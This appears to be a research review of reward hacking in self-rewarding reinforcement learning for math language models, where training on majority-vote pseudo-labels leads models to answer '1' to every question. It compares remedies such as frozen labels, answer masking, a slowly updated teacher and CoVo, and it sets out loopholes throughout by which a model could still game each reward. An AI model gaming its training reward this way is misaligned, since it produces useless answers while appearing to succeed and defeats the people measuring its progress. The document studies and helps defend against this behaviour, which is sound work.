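An experiment with deliberately wrong rewards supports this account. When the researchers reversed 30 percent of the true rewards at random, the expected update shrank to 40 percent of its size but kept its direction. They then reversed the same share using the same rule on every question, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The alignment among the errors rose from at most 0.0014 to more than 0.04, and the update no longer pointed in the right direction. A growing preference for the answer 1 would also be an error shared across questions.

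### What the matching updates leave open

The match with true answers at the start of training does not predict which runs will escape. The estimated cosine was 0.998 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.997 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two of the five models. Yet Ye and colleagues trained the Qwen model until it answered 1 to nearly everything, and He and colleagues saw its accuracy fall on the larger subsets of DAPO. Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama model got worse at mathematics while its majority-vote reward rose. The training questions differed between the papers, but a nearly perfect match at the start clearly does not rule out a later collapse.

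The measurements of error alignment also stop at step 20, when the model had trained on 5,120 questions and written about 82,000 rollouts. The SRT model peaked on DAPO only after at least 6,400 questions, 205,000 rollouts and 400 steps. It would have shown no collapse by the equivalent point, whether that is counted in questions, rollouts or steps. The findings therefore don't conflict with the recorded collapses, and they help explain why training goes well before them.

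*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that, even without a collapse, training on the majority vote led to lower majority-vote accuracy on held-out problems than training on true answers. Training on the vote mostly made single responses more reliable, but it also taught the model something new. On held-out problems where the original model's majority answer was wrong, the trained model's majority answer was correct about three times as often as resampling alone would explain.

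The researchers expect the vote to fail where errors are shared, such as on widely held misconceptions or on questions that the model revisits until errors accumulate. The first example could describe the start of the exploit, if a model's tendency to answer 1 when unsure counts as a misconception. The second fits the recorded runs less well, because the SRT model collapsed during or shortly after its first pass through DAPO, and He and colleagues found that the smallest and most repeated sets were the safest. Repetition may reinforce wrong answers to particular questions, but that is different from spreading one answer to all of them.

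### Is collapse only a matter of time?

He et al. make the strongest claim about the long run, that self-reward methods differ "only in when rather than whether collapse occurs." Their tuning study supports this for training on large sets, as do the two DAPO collapses in Shafayat et al.'s experiments.

Their own results on small sets are an exception, which they acknowledge. Once a model's sampled answers agree with each other on every question, more training on the same questions should make little difference. But adding new questions to keep the model improving would restore the disagreement that drives the learning, and so bring back the risk of the exploit.

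Models specialized for mathematics may be another exception, since only they made lasting gains in the comparison by Rahman and colleagues. This is possibly because their most common answer is more often correct, which would agree with He and colleagues' emphasis on the model prior.

Specialization does not give lasting protection on every dataset, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also specialized for mathematics and it collapsed on DAPO. The choice of questions could explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues had removed questions that the original model never solved, and competition problems as hard as DAPO's would include many of these. The length of training could also explain it. If the paper's general settings apply, the successful runs lasted 496 steps, or about 31 passes through 1,024 questions. Despite that repetition, they may have ended too early to show a collapse, because the SRT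 model was near its best at the same step.

Most of the evidence that runs on larger sets escape therefore comes from runs that stopped at about the point where the best-documented collapse began. Continuing one of the successful runs for several thousand steps, on thousands of questions, would show whether it had escaped or had ended before it could collapse. The run would also need to record the top-answer share, because a late fall in accuracy alone would again not show what the model had learned to write.

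## Intervention experiments: what prevents the exploit

Training curves show when a model collapses, but changing one part of the training gives better evidence of the cause. Researchers have changed where the pseudo-labels come from, which questions the model trains on, and which words the reward can reinforce. If a change stops the collapse, that part of the training probably contributed to it.

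A remedy can remove the incentive to give the same answer to every question, or it can leave the incentive in place but make that behavior harder to learn. To tell which, we can calculate the reward for a model that always answers 1. Under the plain majority vote, this model gets the maximum reward, which is also 1. The papers did not run this test on their remedies, so the rewards given here for such a model are calculated from the published rules, not measured in experiments.

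### Freezing the pseudo-labels

Shafayat and colleagues tested a version of SRT in which the pseudo-labels stay fixed during training. They took majority votes from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained the model on the winning answers. Training was much more stable than with SRT, and accuracy was comparable. They concluded that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can make training unstable.

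With stored labels, a model that always answers 1 gets an average reward equal to the share of questions whose label is 1. If 1 is as common among the labels as among the correct answers in MATH, that average is 0.024 instead of 1.

Stored labels also discourage the constant answer in a model that gives it almost every time. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts answer 1 and the other matches the stored label. That rollout gets an advantage of +0.94, whereas a fresh vote would give it −0.94. But if all 16 rollouts answer 1 and the stored label is different, every reward and advantage is 0, so stored labels are better at preventing the exploit than at reversing it.

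The labels still contain the original model's mistakes. If its vote was wrong on 40 percent of the questions, a model that solved every question would average a reward of 0.6, while one that reproduced every original vote would average 1. Training on these labels was nevertheless stable. This result, He and colleagues' results on small training sets, and the canceling errors in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggest that the feedback from the model to its labels matters more than wrong labels alone.

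This remedy gives the clearest evidence about the cause, because both runs use majority votes from the same model and differ mainly in when the votes take place. Shafayat and colleagues present the result as training curves, so it is hard to say exactly how much the stored labels raise or lower accuracy.

### Stopping early and using easier questions

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, along with the correct answers. They chose the point in training where accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that point.

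Early stopping doesn't change the reward, so a model that always answers 1 would still earn a reward of 1. It also requires some known correct answers, although far fewer than ordinary training. With one response per problem, the standard error of accuracy on 174 problems is up to about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to locate a shallow peak. The top-answer share could serve as a warning without any known correct answers, but it wouldn't detect a model that had learned to give varied wrong answers.

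Another experiment used only the easiest third of DAPO for training, about 5,800 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 32 times, and the problems were ranked in two ways, by how often the model was right and by how often it gave its most common answer, which can be measured without an answer key. With both selections, the model kept its gains through three passes and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers.

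Three passes through the easy third of DAPO take about 1,087 steps, the same as one pass through the whole set. Accuracy in the full DAPO run peaked at 400 to 600 steps, so the easier questions kept the model stable for roughly twice as long. This evidence supports only the claim in the paper's main text that the easy subset delays reward hacking. A figure caption says that the subset "prevents reward hacking", but an appendix says that the collapse could still happen with more training.

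With the easy questions, always answering "1" would still have earned the full reward, but the model had little to gain from it. Its self-reward quickly came close to 1 and then settled around 0.9, so unanimous answers on every question could have added only about 0.1. In Ding's two-answer model, a question stops amplifying a shared push once the favored answer has more than 79 percent of the probability, and many of the easy questions were probably past that point.

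### Blocking updates to the answer

Ye and colleagues recorded a run in which the model's word probabilities drifted much faster in the answer than in the reasoning. Their remedy, Outcome-Masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), blocks the updates to the answer.

OM-GRPO sets a rollout's advantage to zero for the tokens inside `\boxed{}`. The answer still determines the reward, but the reward can only change the reasoning and the formatting around the answer.

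This might help in cases like the sucrose rollout that Rahman and colleagues show, where ordinary training can reinforce the winning answer with little net effect on the written reasoning. With the mask, the update can't directly reinforce a boxed 0.

OM-GRPO also changes each rollout's reward to the share of answers that match its own, so in the earlier example with five 12s, two 15s and one 9, the rewards would be 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The program then shows the model its solutions in pairs and asks for only a final answer each time. Eight rollouts make 56 ordered pairs, which bring the total to 64 answers. After early training, the model chose the correct answer about 90 percent of the time when one of the two solutions was correct.

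The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on 7,500 MATH problems.

| Training method | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average over nine benchmarks | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.6% | 32.6% | Yes |
| Full OM-GRPO | 67.3% | 35.2% | No |
| OM-GRPO without pairwise comparisons | 65.0% | 34.3% | No |
| OM-GRPO without the mask | 64.2% | 34.2% | Yes |
| True answers | 68.3% | 35.6% | No |

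The majority-vote score comes from the model's best checkpoint, which was saved before the collapse. Full OM-GRPO scored 7.7 points higher on MATH-500, but the mask accounts for only part of this gain. Removing the mask from the full method lowered the score by 3.1 points, and removing the comparisons lowered it by 2.3.

The last column is better evidence about the cause than the benchmark scores. The version without the mask and the version without the comparisons scored almost the same, but only the one without the mask collapsed. Its score of 64.2 percent must come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, since accuracy afterward was close to zero. A high benchmark score for a saved checkpoint therefore does not show that training was stable.

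Ye and colleagues also tried weakening the updates to the answer instead of blocking them. At a quarter of the normal strength, training remained stable. At half strength, accuracy gradually declined, and at three quarters it quickly collapsed. This pattern strengthens the case that updates to the answer drive the collapse. It would also fit if the mask only delays the collapse and the runs with the weakest updates ended too soon to show it.

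The longest runs lasted ten passes, or about 586 steps. The masked model stayed close to the one trained on true answers throughout. With the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, accuracy under plain majority voting rose from 76.3 to 79.8 percent, then fell to 75.1. The masked model peaked at 80.6 percent and ended at 80.3.

Masking lets the vote improve as the model does, unlike a method with fixed labels. On 3,795 questions, none of the model's first eight attempts was correct, so a label stored from those attempts would have been wrong. During training, the model solved about 65 percent of these questions at least once. This figure overstates how much the model learned, because repeated attempts alone produce some successes. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 38 percent chance of solving it at least once in 48 attempts.

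### Could the reasoning lead to the same answer?

The mask in OM-GRPO removes the most direct route to a constant answer, but a model that always answers 1 still earns the maximum reward. All its rollouts agree, and when it compares two of its solutions, it answers 1 again.

Ye and colleagues offer a proof that masking prevents collapse onto one answer. It has two main steps:

- The reward cannot directly change the probability of a token in the answer, so any gain in agreement has to come through the reasoning.
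- Changing the reasoning is expensive, because the drift penalty adds up over its tokens. If a fixed fraction of the tokens changes, the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

The proof includes the caveat that the answer still depends on the model's internal state after the reasoning, which training can change. The second step is weaker because a model could keep all its working and add one sentence at the end, "So the answer is 1," which it would then copy into the box. The penalty for that sentence does not grow with the length of the working. If the original model would have ended its reasoning this way 2 percent of the time, training it to always do so could reduce the reward by as little as 0.02 at the paper's penalty coefficient.

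The model could also shorten its reasoning, but the proof takes the length as given. The collapsed SRT model wrote only a few words before its boxed answer of 1, and OM-GRPO would reinforce those words if they led to the winning answer. OM-GRPO should therefore protect better against collapses like the sucrose case than against those where the reasoning disappears.

The measurements show no sign of either route. With the mask, drift stayed low in the answer and under control in the reasoning, and the most common answer's share of all answers stayed close to its level under training with true answers. Ye and colleagues also report that the reasoning did not become uniform among rollouts for the same question. That check might not detect a single added sentence, but a constant answer would show up in the answer counts. Because of those counts, this is the best-documented success among the remedies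 that keep updating their pseudo-labels.

These results come mainly from MATH, where the known collapse left the reasoning intact. *Co-rewarding* reports that majority-vote training on DAPO made responses much shorter. A masked run on DAPO would be a harder test, because the model seems more likely to abandon its reasoning there.

### Agreement across paraphrases

The first method in *Co-rewarding* requires agreement between two versions of a question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question without changing its mathematical meaning. The model being trained answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each version is used as the pseudo-label for the other.

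Using two differently worded versions of each question makes it harder to earn reward with an answer that depends on the wording. But a model that always answers 1 still earns the full reward on both versions.

The experiments match this prediction. Training with paraphrases stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 English-language questions. The researchers suggest that MATH questions may be easier to rephrase in varied ways. Since a constant answer earns full reward on both datasets, the paraphrases may only have delayed the collapse on MATH. When Ye and colleagues ran the paraphrase method on MATH for ten passes, training eventually became unstable and the outputs grew more random.

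Exchanging the labels helped somewhat. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on MATH scored 50.2 percent on MATH-500 with the exchange, and 48.0 percent when it trained on both versions of each question but voted on them separately. The extra questions alone therefore don't explain the gain.

### A teacher that changes slowly

The second method in *Co-rewarding* takes the votes from another copy of the model, called the teacher. The teacher answers each question eight times, and the student earns reward for matching the teacher's most common answer. After each step, the teacher's parameters move slightly toward the student's:

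new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student.

The weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so at each step the teacher moves about 1 percent of the way toward the student at first and about 0.01 percent at the end. After 300 steps, the original model would still have a weight of roughly 23 percent in the teacher's parameters. Most of the change happens early. In the second half of the run, the teacher would cover only about a quarter of the remaining distance to the student, even if the student's parameters stayed fixed.

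If the student suddenly answered 1 to every question, the teacher would still give mostly different answers. The student's reward would drop sharply, because it would earn reward only on the questions where the teacher's vote was also 1, perhaps 2.4 percent of them. If the student kept answering 1 for long enough, the teacher would follow, and once both copies gave that answer, the reward would reach its maximum of 1. A gradual shift toward answering 1 could avoid the initial drop if the teacher kept pace.

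This version remained stable on both MATH and DAPO-14k. In a second experiment with labels from the original model, the researchers tested a teacher that never changed. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after training on DAPO-14k.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 78.6% | 42.8% |
| Current model, with paraphrases | 78.4% | 46.0% |
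| Original model, never updated | 78.0% | 45.0% |
| Slowly changing teacher | 80.6% | 49.8% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 49.4% |

The slowly changing teacher scored 2.6 points higher than the fixed one with the Qwen model and 4.8 points higher with the Llama model. The difference is due to label accuracy, which rose with the slow teacher, stayed almost flat with the fixed one, and fell to nearly zero when the current model supplied the labels. Unlike the fixed teacher, the slow teacher lets the model benefit from its own improvement, but the model can still return to giving the same answer to every question.

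The method's stability may depend on the schedule for α. The teacher hardly changes late in training, so a run of a few hundred steps ends with nearly fixed labels. Keeping α at 0.99 for several thousand steps would help test this, because the teacher could then follow the student throughout.

### Rewarding a consistent path to the answer

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the exploit by making the reward depend on the reasoning as well as the answer. Their method, CoVo, stops at several points in each rollout and calculates how likely the model would be to give each of the answers found in the sample. It then computes two quantities:

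- **Consistency** is the fraction of these points at which the rollout's own final answer is the most likely one.
- **Volatility** is the position of the last point at which another answer is more likely, as a fraction of the number of points.

Suppose there are ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and the rollout's own answer is the most likely one from point 3 onward. The rollout's consistency is then 0.7 and its volatility is 0.2. In the researchers' samples, correct rollouts settled on their final answer earlier and wavered less than incorrect ones.

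CoVo represents each rollout as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. An answer's reward is the length of the average arrow among the rollouts that gave it. The number of rollouts doesn't directly affect this average, so a single rollout with a consistency of 0.9 can earn a higher reward than 15 rollouts with a consistency of 0.6. This could protect a correct minority answer while the model's reasoning still points to it.

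But once a model always answers 1, that is the only answer in the sample and automatically the most likely at every point, so consistency is 1, volatility is 0 and the reward is 1, the maximum. Zhang and colleagues focus on questions that receive several different answers, and if the program skips unanimous questions, the model gets no update. Training doesn't move the model away from the constant answer in either case.

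Nearly collapsed models have a similar problem. CoVo measures the reasoning with the same model that has acquired the bias. If that model is strongly biased toward 1, then 1 will probably be the answer it rates most likely at every point, regardless of the reasoning so far. A rare rollout with the correct answer would have low consistency and receive less reward.

The method also adds a curiosity bonus for less predictable reasoning. The bonus rises when the model gives low probability to the words it writes, and falls when its probabilities are far from evenly spread. It does not depend on whether the words make sense. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, completely random words would get a bonus of about 11.9, while the maximum reward for consistency is 1. If the program adds the two parts without rescaling them, as the published formula does, output like that of the SRT run, with random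 words and a boxed 1, would score very highly.

The benchmark results for CoVo show no collapse to a constant answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2 percent on MATH-500 when trained with CoVo, compared with 51.8 percent when trained with GRPO on true answers. CoVo can therefore train a useful model, but its reward does not rule out the constant answer that Zhang and colleagues give as their example of reward hacking.

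### Penalties and checks with code

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds penalties for overconfident outputs and for questions on which the rollouts rarely agree. The penalty for low agreement can't affect a model that always answers 1, because its rollouts always agree. The overconfidence penalty could reduce that model's reward, but a penalty calculated only from the answers to one question would equally penalize a model that is always right. Ye and colleagues classify the method as regularization, which restrains training without changing its basic aim, and argue that the shortcut remains difficult to eliminate.

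*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds information from outside the vote by running code to check rollouts and giving more weight to those the code supports. In the sucrose example, a short calculation would give 68.4 and contradict the boxed 0.

Giving extra weight to answers that code supports can change the result only if the sample contains a better answer. If all 16 rollouts answer 1, 1 wins even if the code supports none of them, unless the program can reject every candidate. If one rollout gives the correct answer with the code's support and the other 15 answer 1, the correct vote must count more than 15 times as much as each of the others to win. The check also has to be independent of the exploit, because a model that has learned to answer 1 to everything might write code that prints 1.

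Such checks could still stop the exploit early, while correct answers remain common. They could also provide the trusted outside answers that Dasgupta and Ghosh's stronger result for crowd workers requires. But some questions are hard to check with a short program, and the vote would work much as before on those.

### Which remedies make the constant unprofitable

The next table compares the reward a model would get for always answering 1, at first and after doing so for a long time. It assumes that 2.4 percent of the original pseudo-labels are 1.

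| Remedy | Reward at first | Reward later | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 0.024 | 0.024 | Stable |
| Slowly changing teacher | About 0.024 | Rises to 1 | Stable on MATH and DAPO-14k |
| Early stopping | 1 | 1 | Training ends near the peak |
| Easiest third of DAPO | 1 | 1 | No collapse in three passes |
| Answer masking | 1, not counting the format point | 1, not counting the format point | Stable for ten passes through MATH |
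| Paraphrases | 1 | 1 | Collapse on DAPO-14k |
| CoVo, without the curiosity bonus | 1, or no update | 1, or no update | Accuracy close to training with true answers |
| Code-weighted vote | 1 if no rollout differs | 1 if no rollout differs | Not tested on a constant answer |

Only stored labels permanently keep the model from gaining by giving the same answer to every question. Comparing answers across questions, as in Ding's diversity bonus or the payments to crowd workers, could do the same without holding the labels fixed, but it would still allow other arbitrary answering rules. The remaining remedies rely on the model not reaching the constant answer, or on stopping training before it does.

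An intervention can work even if it leaves the reward for a constant answer unchanged, because training follows a particular path and the model may never find that reward. Masking left the reward unchanged and still worked well, which suggests that the path matters a great deal. If so, success on one dataset is weaker evidence for success on another, because training on different questions may follow a path that does lead to the constant answer.

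### Small models and short runs

Most of these experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 14 billion. Ye and colleagues note that masking remains untested at much larger scales. A stronger model may start with more reliable votes, but it may also learn to give the same answer to every question in ways that a smaller model does not.

The runs were also short. Ten passes through MATH at 128 questions per step take about 586 steps, which is within the range where accuracy peaked in the SRT run on DAPO. Ye and colleagues used a peak learning rate three times as high and twice as many rollouts per step, so their run was a more demanding test than the step count suggests, but it repeated the same 7,500 questions. None of these experiments tested a remedy over several thousand steps with a steady supply of new, difficult questions, which is what continued self-improvement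 would require.

Unlike the stability curves, the benchmark comparisons don't show the baselines' later collapse, because Ye and colleagues report collapsing baselines at their best checkpoint. They chose that checkpoint using a validation set with correct answers. This favors majority voting, since someone without an answer key could not choose the checkpoint in the same way.

Some of the gains are too small to rank the methods. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 50.0 percent (±1.8 points) on MATH-500 when trained with OM-GRPO and 48.4 percent (±3.0 points) when trained with majority voting. These margins of error appear to come from sampling one trained model repeatedly rather than from repeating the training. In Ding's simulations, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not, so a single stable run could be partly luck.

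A model that gives the same answer to every open-ended math question can't reach high accuracy, so the stable runs did avoid the exploit for as long as they lasted. Researchers could test whether a remedy removes the incentive to give a constant answer, or only keeps the model away from it, by starting from a partly collapsed checkpoint that answers 1 to most questions but still sometimes gives the right answer. Training on stored labels from the original model should move it back toward its earlier answers. Masking and paraphrases probably would not, because the majority answer to most questions would still be 1.
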